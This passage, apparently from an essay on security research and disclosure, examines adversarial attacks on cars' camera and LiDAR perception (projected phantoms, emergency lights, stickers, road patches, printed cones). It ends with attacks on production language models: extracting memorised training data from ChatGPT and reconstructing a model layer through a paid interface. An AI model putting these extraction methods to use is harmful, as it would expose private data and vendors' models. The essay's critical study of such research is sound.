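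The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing where the pedestrian seemed to be. On the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues guess that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and lets the camera alone trigger the brakes, but only Tesla could confirm this.

In October 2020 the group published tests on a Tesla with a newer computer. They stood a 42-inch television in a closed campus road as a stand-in for a digital billboard and played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. According to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an image had to last 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably, but only an eighth of a second to fool the Mobileye.

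The summary at the top of the project page mixes these results up, pairing the briefest flash with the most dramatic reaction. It says the Tesla stopped for a sign that lasted 125 milliseconds, but that figure is from the Mobileye test. The group's fuller account of the billboard test gives 500 milliseconds. The difference matters because the attack is supposed to be hard to notice, and a driver is much more likely to notice a stop sign that lasts half a second.

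### Six months of emails

The researchers first contacted both companies through their bug bounty programmes in early May 2019 and kept writing to them until October. They published the first paper in June, with a note that disclosure was still under way.

Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reports the companies' replies as the researchers described them to its reporter. Neither company had answered Threatpost's own questions by publication. Mobileye reportedly found "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", saying that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that this was good enough.

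Tesla declined to comment on how a car behaves after someone has changed its internal configuration. The researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature for one demonstration, and they left that demonstration out of their paper. They told Threatpost that the change did not affect how the car reacted to the pedestrian or the false lanes. If so, Tesla had a good reason to ignore the stop sign, but it did not answer the two more important findings.

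When Wired asked about the billboard tests in 2020, Tesla replied that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel. Tesla's press kit contained an almost identical sentence, which Ars Technica had quoted that January in an article Cyber@BGU reposted as *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not give the road their full attention while using Autopilot. Ars Technica cited a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel. Even a perfect driver could only partly protect against a false stop, because the danger comes from the car behind and the driver can cut the braking short only after it has started.

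### Can intended behaviour be a vulnerability?

Mobileye and the researchers agreed about more than Mobileye's reply suggests. Both thought the system had done what its makers built it to do, but they disagreed about whether that was good enough. "Phantoms are definitely not bugs," Nassi and colleagues wrote on their page. No programmer had made a mistake that an extra line of code would correct. The researchers still called the behaviour a "fundamental flaw", because the makers had trained their models to find objects but not to tell real objects from pictures.

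In a conventional security case, US agencies treated the missing identity check in St. Jude's bedside transmitter as a vulnerability, even though the software may have run exactly as written. Similarly, a driver who buys a sign reader relies on it to report the signs that apply to the road, so a projected speed limit exploits a vulnerability whether or not Mobileye intended its device to accept pictures.

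Mobileye reasonably replies that road signs carry no proof that they are genuine. A prankster who put up a convincing metal sign would fool human drivers too, and nobody would blame the camera. But a driver who glimpsed "90" on the wall of a building in a 30 km/h street would probably disregard it, and the attacker exploits the device's failure to do the same.

Readers on Slashdot argued over the same point. One asked what the flaw was, since a car with contradictory information had done "exactly what it should" by stopping. Another compared the Tesla to a phone that unlocks when someone shows it a photograph of its owner. But a phone that rejects its owner's real face only makes the owner type a code, while a car that mistakes a real pedestrian for a projection may kill them. A carmaker could therefore knowingly accept some unnecessary braking, and Ars Technica thought the Tesla had mostly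 responded "pretty reasonably and well".

That defence is much stronger when the system detects a pedestrian than when it reads a speed limit. A sign reader can safely wait a little longer before announcing that the limit has tripled, so there is little reason for it to accept a sign after a tenth of a second. Even a vendor with good reasons to leave the behaviour alone can correct what users believe about it. Mobileye could have told its customers that the device sometimes reports numbers from walls and billboards, and Tesla could have warned that a picture may trigger the brakes, without issuing a patch or admitting that anyone had written bad code.

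### The case for alarm

The project page lists six reasons why phantom attacks are dangerous. The attacker can work remotely, leave no evidence at the scene and buy the equipment for a few hundred dollars, all without special expertise, inside knowledge of the model or complex preparation. According to the page, earlier attacks required skill, long preparation, full knowledge of the model and a visit to the scene.

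Most of these points are true of some phantom attack, but no single experiment demonstrated all of them. The group used a drone to show that an attack could be remote, but the target was the Mobileye, which cannot brake. When the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian, someone was standing nearby with the projector. That projection also took some preparation. Nassi told Threatpost that the team had to distort the figure so that it would look upright to the camera, and brighten it because roads reflect light poorly. An attacker could use a billboard from another country, but only by breaking into it, which the researchers did not attempt. Hiding a sign in an advertisement also took expertise, since the researchers wrote an algorithm to find the parts where viewers were least likely to notice it.

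The claim about evidence is also too broad, because a passing car's camera may record a projection even though it leaves nothing physical behind. The contrast with earlier work is selective, since McAfee's strip of tape required no skill or knowledge of the model.

The six reasons concern how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone would want to carry one out or how much harm a car does by slowing from 18 mph to 14. The researchers told Threatpost that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack outside research. That statement belonged next to the list, because it would have changed how a driver read the other points. It was also missing from the Ben-Gurion University press release (2020), which left out both vendors' replies and warned that attackers could manipulate a car "into endangering its passengers".

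Threatpost made the Mobileye result look worse by describing both systems as level 2. Ars Technica was more sceptical and did not "necessarily agree with the spin" Nassi put on his work. It pointed out that when the Tesla followed the false lanes, the driver in the video braked and took control, as a driver should. That is a fair point, although a driver in an experiment knows something is about to happen.

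### GhostBusters

The researchers published a defence, GhostBusters, which is more than many finders do for vendors. It uses four small neural networks to examine a sign after the car's ordinary software has detected it. One checks whether the sign belongs in that place, another whether its surface looks like a sign or like bricks and leaves, a third whether it is unnaturally bright, and a fourth whether the scene has depth. A fifth network combines their outputs to classify the sign as real or fake.

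On the group's test pictures, GhostBusters recognised 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. It took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. These results are evidence that a camera-based system can distinguish phantoms from real signs, and so that the behaviour is avoidable.

The GhostBusters test is weaker evidence that a carmaker could install the defence now. The 5,108 test pictures came from the same two collections as the training pictures, one of night drives in a city and one of projections on nine surfaces. Even if all of them had shown real signs, a perfect score would be compatible with wrongly rejecting about one real sign in 1,700. Cars pass enormous numbers of signs, and ignoring a real stop sign could be much worse than obeying a false one. The group also trained GhostBusters on road signs, so its results do not show that it would have stopped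 the Tesla from braking for the pedestrian.

### Flashing lights on a parked Ford

Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit 16 stationary emergency vehicles. According to Hope (2024), in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*, the crashes caused 15 injuries and one death. They were the starting point for the 2024 study by Feldman, Shams and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the Japanese company Fujitsu, who suspected that the flashing lights had contributed.

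The researchers could not test Tesla's software, so they bought five dashcams on Amazon, made by HP, Pelsee, Azdome, Imagebon and Rexing. Sellers market these as driver-assistance products with features such as collision warnings, but the researchers used them only as cameras. They put an emergency light on a parked Ford Fiesta and filmed the car for 30 seconds with the light off and 30 seconds with it on. They ran the recordings through four open-source detectors, including YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which the stop-sign researchers had also used.

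A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold. With the light off, the car's score was mostly steady. With it on, the score rose and fell, at times dropping below 0.4, which could be low enough for a system to miss the car. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, showed that the score changed about 1.3 times a second, the same rate that a light sensor measured from the lamp. This is good evidence that the lamp caused the changes.

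The effect varied widely. In daylight the detectors' confidence scores stayed high. With one blue lamp, Faster R-CNN still found the car in about 90% of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue lamp, a fifth of the scores fell below 0.4. The team also tried object trackers, which follow an object from frame to frame and might have made up for missed detections, but they did not help.

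The 2025 version added footage from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. In two sample frames, the detector SSD scored a car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The Tesla footage made the evidence more relevant to the crashes, but the detectors were still open source. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that someone would have to check whether the result applied to Tesla's own software. They also cited a review's warning that an error in one AI component does not necessarily lead to a collision.

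### Who heard about the lights

The team notified NHTSA, Tesla and the five dashcam makers, and later another carmaker that it called "manufacturer C". It did not list the people who maintain the four detectors among those notified, even though the dashcams had only supplied pictures. The problem arises from the combination of a camera, a lamp and a model, so no one was clearly responsible for it.

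NHTSA replied that it knew of "some advanced driver assistance systems that have not responded appropriately" around emergency lights. This supports the researchers' suspicion more than their own dashcam tests could, because the regulator can demand information from carmakers. But NHTSA named no manufacturer and did not attribute any crash to the lights.

Tesla thanked the team and said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty. That answer suits a stop sign hidden in an advertisement, but not a police car with its lights on, which is an ordinary part of driving at night and needs no attacker. Feldman and colleagues had said on their project page that the effect is a safety issue if the lights are there by chance and a security issue if someone puts them there to cause harm. A bounty programme may reasonably exclude safety faults, but someone at the company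 still has to receive reports of them.

### From dashcams to Tesla crashes

Nassi was careful in interviews. "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles," he told Wired, adding that he did not know whether the vulnerability still existed (the university's cyber centre, Cyber@BGU, reposted the article as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*). In the project page's FAQ, the answer to the question about the Tesla crashes is "We do not know", with an explanation that Teslas also used other sensors.

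The abstract on the same page, however, states that the effect does "cause autonomous vehicles to crash near emergency vehicles". As with the stop-sign stickers in 2017, the caution was in the FAQ rather than alongside the bold claim in the abstract. The 2025 abstract more accurately states that the lights cause vehicles to "fail to detect objects". But the body of that paper still states that the risk "has already led to 16 documented accidents", a few paragraphs after a disclaimer that the findings may not explain those accidents.

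Nassi suspected the lights because ambulances, police cars and fire engines differ in shape and size. But these vehicles also all stop in places where drivers do not expect a stationary vehicle. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare crashes by day and by night, or with the lights on and off, and the group had no access to the crash reports. NHTSA had investigated for three years and concluded that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers paid attention, and Tesla recalled the software as a result. NHTSA's finding does not rule out the lights, because driver inattention and camera errors could both have contributed.

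Wired handled the link well. Its headline was broader than the evidence, but by the fourth paragraph Wired had explained that the researchers tested no particular driving system, that the dashcams served as cameras, and that carmakers might not use these detectors at all. It also described NHTSA's conclusion about drivers.

Other outlets included the facts but still suggested that Tesla was involved. The subheading of Jalopnik's *Flashing Lights On Emergency Vehicles Can Cause 'Digital Epileptic Seizure'* suggested that the effect might explain the crashes, although the article said that nobody had tested Autopilot. The Autopian's *Flashing Lights Can Also Cause Cars To Have 'Digital Epileptic Seizures'* reported that the researchers had found the problem in cars with systems "like Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise", then quoted the full description of the dashcam experiment, which contradicts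 that claim. Hope quoted "We do not know", but under a headline about self-driving cars.

The most useful coverage for drivers was among the shortest. Government Technology's *Can emergency vehicle lights confuse automated driving systems* noted that the team had not tested Autopilot. It then suggested driving manually when an emergency vehicle is parked ahead, which is sensible whether or not the lights caused any of the 16 crashes.

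### "EpileptiCar"

Naming a machine-learning flaw is useful because these flaws often have no CVE number, and a name gives engineers and reporters something to search for. A name can also attract attention to a problem that no single vendor is responsible for. The team named its finding EpileptiCar and described it as a "digital epileptic seizure", a phrase that headlines repeated.

The seizure metaphor is misleading. It has some basis, since flashing lights do trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy. But a seizure affects a whole person, so the name suggests that a whole car loses control. The researchers measured a number going up and down in software that was not driving anything. Manufacturing Business Technology presented the metaphor as the finding in its headline, *Emergency vehicle lights are giving driverless cars digital seizures*, although the study involved no driverless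 cars. The Autopian began its article with a memory of a classmate's seizure, which made the subject more frightening without making it clearer.

The remedy's name had a similar effect. Caracetamol, from "car" and the painkiller paracetamol, combines detectors retrained on pictures of emergency lights with software that removes glare. In the 2025 version, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for YOLO and from 0.63 to 0.81 for Faster R-CNN, but only from 0.49 to 0.56 for SSD. The team did not report how often the retrained detectors detected cars that were not there, an error that could make a real car brake unnecessarily. Jalopnik nevertheless suggested that Caracetamol "could be the medicine for Tesla's software woes", although nobody had shown that Tesla's software had this problem.

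By 2025 the team had renamed the effect PaniCar. The new name drops the medical comparison but still describes a car's reaction, although the experiments had recorded only a detector's. The group had chosen a better title in 2021, when it replaced *MobilBye*, a pun mocking one company, with *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*. The plain title is harder to remember, but an owner can tell from it which device the researchers tested and what they did to it.

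## Tests on cars on sale, and how their makers were told

The experiments on Teslas and Mobileye devices covered only one or two products each, so they did not show whether other cars would misread an altered sign. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University therefore tried published attacks on four recent car models. Most of the attacks failed, but two worked every time on one of the cars, and the researchers had to decide how much to reveal about that car.

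### Four cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) started from six earlier studies in which a printed sticker or poster had made a detector miss a real sign or report one that wasn't there. Only two of the six had tested a car on sale, and each of those two had used one car model and made one attempt per test.

Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that hid signs and had also worked on detectors other than the ones they targeted. These were the stop-sign team's 2018 sticker attack, one from 2019, and one from 2022 that had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with the original authors' advice. A failure on a car might only have meant that the copy was poor, so they also tested the copies on the detectors that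 the originals had targeted. The copy of the 2018 attack succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, and the copy of the 2022 attack 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. The copy of the 2019 attack did better than the original, at 84.5% compared with 60.5%.

The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks, designing each set of stickers on one of two public detectors, YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Each set was for either a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both, which made five pairings of car and sign. Three attacks, each designed on both detectors, gave six designs for each pairing, or 30 combinations.

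The team drove each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, with nobody else present and the signs out of sight of any public road. They worked on sunny afternoons, checked the brightness with a light meter and approached each sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. The team had just put up the signs, so the cars could not have relied on map data to identify them. All four cars read the unaltered signs correctly on every drive.

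An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. The timing for speed limits was later because all three cars that read them displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign. The test measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether the car braked or changed its speed.

### What 6.67% means

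The attack failed on all three drives in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on all three in the other two. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that read both kinds of sign. The paper's overall success rate is therefore 6.67% (two out of 30), which Wang and colleagues contrast with the 51.6% that the original papers reported on average for attacks on unfamiliar detectors.

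The gap is large, but the two figures measure different things. The original papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the rooftop tests scored each approach as a whole. A sticker that hides a sign in half the frames could still fail on every approach. The average of 51.6% also combines three very different rates (18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%), which poorly predicted the results on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, which had supposedly worked on a commercial car before, failed on all four cars. The 2018 stickers had the lowest rate, yet one version worked on one car every time.

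The 6.67% average is also not the chance that an altered sign will fool a particular car. On the vulnerable car, two of the six stop-sign designs worked on every drive, while no design worked on the other three cars. The average also depends on which designs the researchers included. Adding six designs that never worked would have lowered it without making any driver safer, since an attacker would choose one that works. The public would learn more from being told that two of six sticker designs hid a stop sign from one of four cars in every test, and that none hid a speed limit sign from any car.

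Three drives also leave a lot to chance, since a design that works on half of all approaches would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues doubt that more drives would have changed much, because the camera captures the sign several times on each approach and no combination gave mixed results. Three drives per sign also took over two hours for each car. Thirty would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed in that time. These are fair reasons to keep the test small, but three failures are still weak evidence that any one car is safe from a given design.

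The paper's estimate of how many cars its results cover is too high. Wang and colleagues write that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They got this figure by adding up the total sales of five brands, but they had tested cars from only four. Without the fifth brand, the share falls to between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. They also tested only one model from each brand, and a company may use different cameras or software in its other models. Like McAfee's figure of 40 million Mobileye cameras, the estimate includes related products that nobody had tested.

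### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the attacks failed partly because of what they call spatial memorisation. Once a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past.

The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove past the place where the sign had been, three of the four cars behaved as though it were still there, every time, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

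A memory of this kind makes it much harder to hide a sign, because the car stores the sign after detecting it clearly once. The stickers therefore have to work from the moment the sign becomes readable until the car passes it. The memory helps someone who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, since the fake has to work only once.

The evidence that memory caused the failures is mixed, however. All six designs failed on the one car that showed no memory, which read only stop signs. On the cars with a memory, attacks succeeded in two of 24 combinations of car and design, both on the same car. The scoring may explain part of this, since a car seems to have counted as reading the stop sign if it displayed the sign at any time before passing it, with or without a memory. The stickers may also have failed simply because patterns designed on public detectors did not suit the cars' own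 software.

Wang and colleagues cautiously call memory "one potential major factor" and acknowledge that they cannot explain why one car's stop-sign recognition was easier to fool than the academic detectors. They speculate that the carmaker may have adjusted the software to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models.

### Every look or any look

Researchers usually summarise an attack by averaging its success over all the frames in which the sign is visible. Wang and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the car's approach and always succeeds in the second, for an average of 50%. If the car remembers signs it has detected, an attack meant to hide a real sign never works, because the car has already detected the sign in the first half. A fake sign with the same average always works, because the car detects it in the second half.

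They therefore propose two measures that take memory into account. Divide the approach into *n* stretches of road, and let *f*ᵢ be the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in stretch *i*. If the car can first read the sign at distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, it gets *d*/(*vt*) separate looks, or *k* = *d*/(*nvt*) in each stretch. The chance of hiding a sign is then

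SysHA = *f*₁ᵏ × *f*₂ᵏ × … × *f*ₙᵏ

and the chance of making the car accept a fake one is

SysAA = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)ᵏ × (1 − *f*₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)ᵏ.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a car sees a sign in five frames, and an attack has a 0.5 probability of succeeding in each frame, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed in all five frames, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To fake a sign, it must succeed in at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The average success rate over frames would be 50% in both cases.

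Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to printed signs that they had photographed outdoors and run through public detectors. In the table, "full access" means they tested the attack on the detector they had used to design it, and "transfer" means they tested it on six others.

| Attack | Average over frames | Calculated for a car with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign, 2018 stickers, full access | 56.8% | 6.6% |
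| Hiding a sign, 2019 attack, full access | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding a sign, 2022 attack, full access | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Hiding a sign, 2019 attack, transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Faking a sign, 2019 attack, full access | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Faking a sign, 2019 attack, transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The 2018 stickers show why the figures for hiding fall so far. They worked in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have a clear view of the sign. For the 2019 attack, hiding a sign seems easier than faking one according to the frame averages, but harder according to the calculated figures.

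This is the main reason a single success rate is a poor public statement of risk. The team never showed the four cars a fake sign, and its own calculation suggests that fakes would work better than stickers. If a reporter accurately wrote that most sticker attacks fail on real cars, readers could reasonably conclude that their cars are safe from altered signs in general, which the tests did not show. It would also be wrong to report that fake signs fool two cars out of three, because the 64.2% is a prediction from public detectors. The public needs to know what the attacker was trying to do, which cars the researchers tested and whether the figure counts frames or whole approaches.

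The formulas are only approximate because they treat each look as independent, when the camera sees the same stickers in the same light and the same software interprets them. If a pattern that fools the software on the first look usually fools it on the next, hiding is easier and faking harder than the formulas predict. The rooftop results fit this, since every combination either worked on all three drives or failed on all three.

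The formulas also suggest that it was unusually hard to hide a sign on the rooftop. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. The cars on the roof therefore had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as they would have had on an ordinary street. Driving slowly was the right choice for safety, but some designs that failed on the roof might do better at normal speeds.

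### Four makers told, five models listed

Before publishing, Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars what they had found, including those whose cars had resisted every attack. To conceal which cars they tested, they list five (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) and explain that they tested only four of them, so the fifth is a decoy. They call this the least they could do to protect the companies, with whom they had agreed on anonymity. They do not report any reply about the substance of the findings, or any repair.

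There is a good argument for not naming the vulnerable car. Two of the four cars could not read stop signs at all, so their displays never help drivers at one. If the paper had named the car that failed, readers would probably have thought it less safe than these two, even though it had a feature they lacked. A company could avoid that bad publicity by leaving the feature out. Three drives per design are also weak evidence for ranking four manufacturers.

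Anonymity is less useful against attackers. The researchers borrowed or rented their cars, and anyone else could do the same with the five on the list.

Owners lose more, because someone who drives one of the five cars cannot find out whether it was the one that missed the stop sign, and so cannot ask the maker whether an update has corrected the fault. Buyers cannot take the result into account when choosing a car. The maker of the decoy also comes under suspicion, although nobody tested its car. Other researchers cannot easily repeat the test either. Wang and colleagues had this difficulty with the 2022 study, which they criticised for testing an unknown vehicle because that made it "questionable" how far its result applied to other cars. When the same attack failed on their own four cars, they could not tell whether one of these was the car it had supposedly fooled. Their list of five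 gives readers more information than the 2022 study did, but readers still cannot tell which car missed the sign.

The missing name matters less for a driver's immediate safety, because the sensible precaution in all five cars is to look for stop signs and not wait for the display to show them. The researchers could have given this advice without breaking their agreement.

McAfee had named Tesla and Mobileye even though neither planned a repair. The agreement with the four carmakers has no published end date, so it protects a company equally whether or not it fixes its software. A fixed end date, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure, would have resolved most of the conflict.

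### A dirty patch of road

Qi Alfred Chen, who leads the Irvine group, had also worked on two earlier attacks. In both, the researchers attacked open-source driving software rather than several companies' cars, then warned companies that were developing similar systems.

The first attack targeted lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed a pattern that looks like dirt on a patch of repaired road but makes the system steer out of the lane. Tesla had dismissed Keen's road stickers because a driver can always take over, so Sato and colleagues required their attack to move the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took to be a driver's average reaction time.

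The researchers targeted OpenPilot, open-source level 2 software that owners can add to more than 80 car models. The software limits how quickly the wheel can turn, so at 45 mph, one bad camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The pattern therefore has to keep working while the car drifts and its view of the road changes. To design it, the researchers' program predicted how the car would move and how that would change the camera's view. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.903 seconds or less on average.

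This is a serious answer to Tesla's argument, but an attack on a local road counted as a success if the car drifted 28.5 centimetres, far enough to cross the lane boundary but not necessarily to hit anything. The attack also assumed full knowledge of the software. One version that worked 93.8% of the time needed eight sheets, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, or about 100 square metres in all. Drivers might mistake the sheets for a road repair, but laying them would take much more work than applying McAfee's strip of tape.

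The abstract reports a "100% collision rate", including in tests with automatic emergency braking. In one of these tests, a real 2019 Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials. The emergency brakes never engaged, and the collision warning sounded only five times. But the researchers fed false lane positions directly into the Camry's software instead of driving it over a dirty patch. They tested the printed pattern separately, on a model road at one-twelfth scale.

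In the FAQ on the project page for *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the team says it did not confirm the complete attack on a real vehicle. OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph, and the team had no private track on which to lay the patches. Once again, the plainest statement of what the researchers had not tested was in an FAQ.

In August 2020 the team began contacting 13 companies that were developing lane-centring systems. Ten replied that they had started investigating, and some met the researchers. The full paper appeared as a preprint in September, about a month after the first messages. That is a shorter wait than is usual in disclosure, though nobody expected a quick patch. A year later, UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research* repeated both figures and reported that the researchers had started work on a defence. It did not include what any of the ten companies had found.

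Notifying a whole industry makes it easier to know whom to warn, a problem Spring and colleagues had identified. A researcher can at least list the companies known to be building lane-centring systems. The warning gives those companies time to test their own products, and it does not single out one company for a weakness that its competitors may share.

Sato and colleagues were also asking the companies to investigate a guess. They had attacked only OpenPilot, and they reasoned that other systems built on similar neural networks must be vulnerable "at least at design level". The rooftop tests later showed that this reasoning can be unreliable, since stickers that fooled public detectors usually failed on cars. The warning was therefore not evidence that 13 products had a vulnerability, but the companies had reason to check, because an attacker who first extracted a product's software might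 do better.

### A traffic cone and 31 companies

The second attack targeted driverless vehicles, which usually combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers expect each sensor to catch the other's mistakes. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out to fool both at once by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera's picture and the laser measurements. Their best-known example is a traffic cone that looks slightly worn.

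Two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, failed to detect the altered objects at least 91% of the time in recorded street scenes. The researchers then 3D-printed some of the objects. A LiDAR on a human-driven car missed one in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up a printed cone evaded both sensors at 85% to 90% of positions. In a simulator, a vehicle running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The researchers explain in the paper's limitations section that cost and safety ruled out a complete test on a real autonomous vehicle.

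On the project page for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, the researchers respond to an objection similar to the one Gilmer and colleagues had raised about stop signs, that an attacker could just throw rocks or nails into the road. They answer that rocks and nails would also endanger human drivers, while they study mistakes that a person would not make. This is a good reason for engineers to fix the problem, but it does not make the attack any more likely, because someone who only wants to cause a crash can still use rocks.

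The team told 31 companies that were developing or testing autonomous vehicles. By 18 May 2021, 19 had replied, and most were still investigating whether the attack affected them and how badly. *Poster* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the count as 18 on 14 January 2022. The number of companies that have replied cannot fall, so either one figure is wrong or the team changed how it counted.

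The university's announcement made stronger claims than the paper. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) opened with a Waymo taxi that had stopped when traffic cones confused it, then asked what would happen if a car drove through a cone designed to avoid detection. The taxi had detected the cones, which is the opposite of the failure in the study, and the researchers had no access to Waymo's software. The announcement also mentioned tests "in simulations and with real vehicles" without explaining that every crash had happened in the simulator. It reported that 19 companies were investigating the threat. In fact 19 had replied, and most but not all of those were investigating. These changes are small, but they all make the danger seem closer, as did the exaggerations in the health press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied.

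Neither team has reported that any company changed a product. Some companies may have done so quietly, and others may have found that the attack did not work on their systems. The published counts show only how many companies answered a message, so readers cannot tell which of these happened. Researchers could more usefully publish how many companies ran a test, how many found a problem and how many corrected it. They could do this without naming anyone, which would also suit the agreement with the four carmakers.

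### How often researchers test real vehicles

Tests like the one on the rooftop are still unusual. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 of attacks on how autonomous vehicles perceive their surroundings, including all three of the Irvine group's attacks described here. By their count, only 15 of the 48 included real-world testing, and even fewer tried different weather and light. The figure of 15 is approximate, because the survey's overview appears to mark outdoor conditions for more studies than that.

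Khan and colleagues count physical tests of any kind, such as putting a printed cone in front of a sensor, so even 15 would overstate how many researchers had tested a complete car. The share that tried an attack on a car as its owner would drive it is probably much smaller.

Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to practical obstacles. Physical tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive equipment, and manufacturers rarely let academics see how their software combines its sensors. Wang and colleagues used a cheaper method, testing borrowed cars on an empty roof for an afternoon each. They could observe only what the dashboard displayed at 5 mph, but that was enough to show that most of the published attacks did not work on these cars.

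The survey itself has the same gap between simulation and the road. To show that attackers could exploit systems with several sensors, Khan and colleagues designed an attack that makes a camera and a LiDAR both report a pedestrian who isn't there. They simulated it by adding pictures and laser points to recorded data. In the introduction, they say the result confirms "a practical and significant threat". Later they say they do not claim the attack would be physically feasible under all conditions, and they list obstacles such as filters in car cameras that block much of the infrared light the attack would need. A reporter who read only the introduction could easily write that researchers had made driverless cars detect pedestrians who weren't there, although the experiment didn't involve a car, a laser or a working sensor.

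## Chatbots and AI assistants: deadlines, fixes and flaws that stay open

To fix a flaw in a car's camera, the maker has to get new software into every affected vehicle. A chatbot usually runs on its vendor's computers, so the vendor can change it for everyone overnight, and users don't have to install an update themselves, whereas Jeep owners in 2015 installed one from a USB stick. But the vendor still needs time to understand the flaw and develop a repair, and users can't see which version they are talking to or easily check whether the repair works.

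### Three disclosures from 2023 and 2024

A chatbot relies on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and memorises some of it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes how researchers recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT drop its chatbot style and repeat memorised text 150 times as often as in normal use (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They recovered more than 10,000 examples of memorised text with $200 of queries.

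The team found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing the method. By then they considered it safe to share, and they wanted to warn developers against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. Several other people had already come across the same trick in early August without realising that the output was training data, so the embargo did more to keep that explanation private than to hide the trick.

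A vendor can block a trick like this one, but the memorised text stays in the model, and another trick may extract it. The people whose details are in that text may never have used ChatGPT, and researchers don't warn them by reporting the flaw to OpenAI.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using answers collected through OpenAI's paid interface for programmers. This layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word the model might produce next. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores can vary in only a limited number of independent ways. With enough answers, the team could work out the length of the list and then the layer itself. For the larger GPT-3.5 they recovered only the length, and estimated that recovering the whole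 layer would cost under $2,000.

Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, so they took unusual care. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others that a variant of the attack might affect. They published because nobody had extracted such precise information from a closed commercial model before, and later work might recover more. Their abstract gives the length of the list for the two small models but not for GPT-3.5. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

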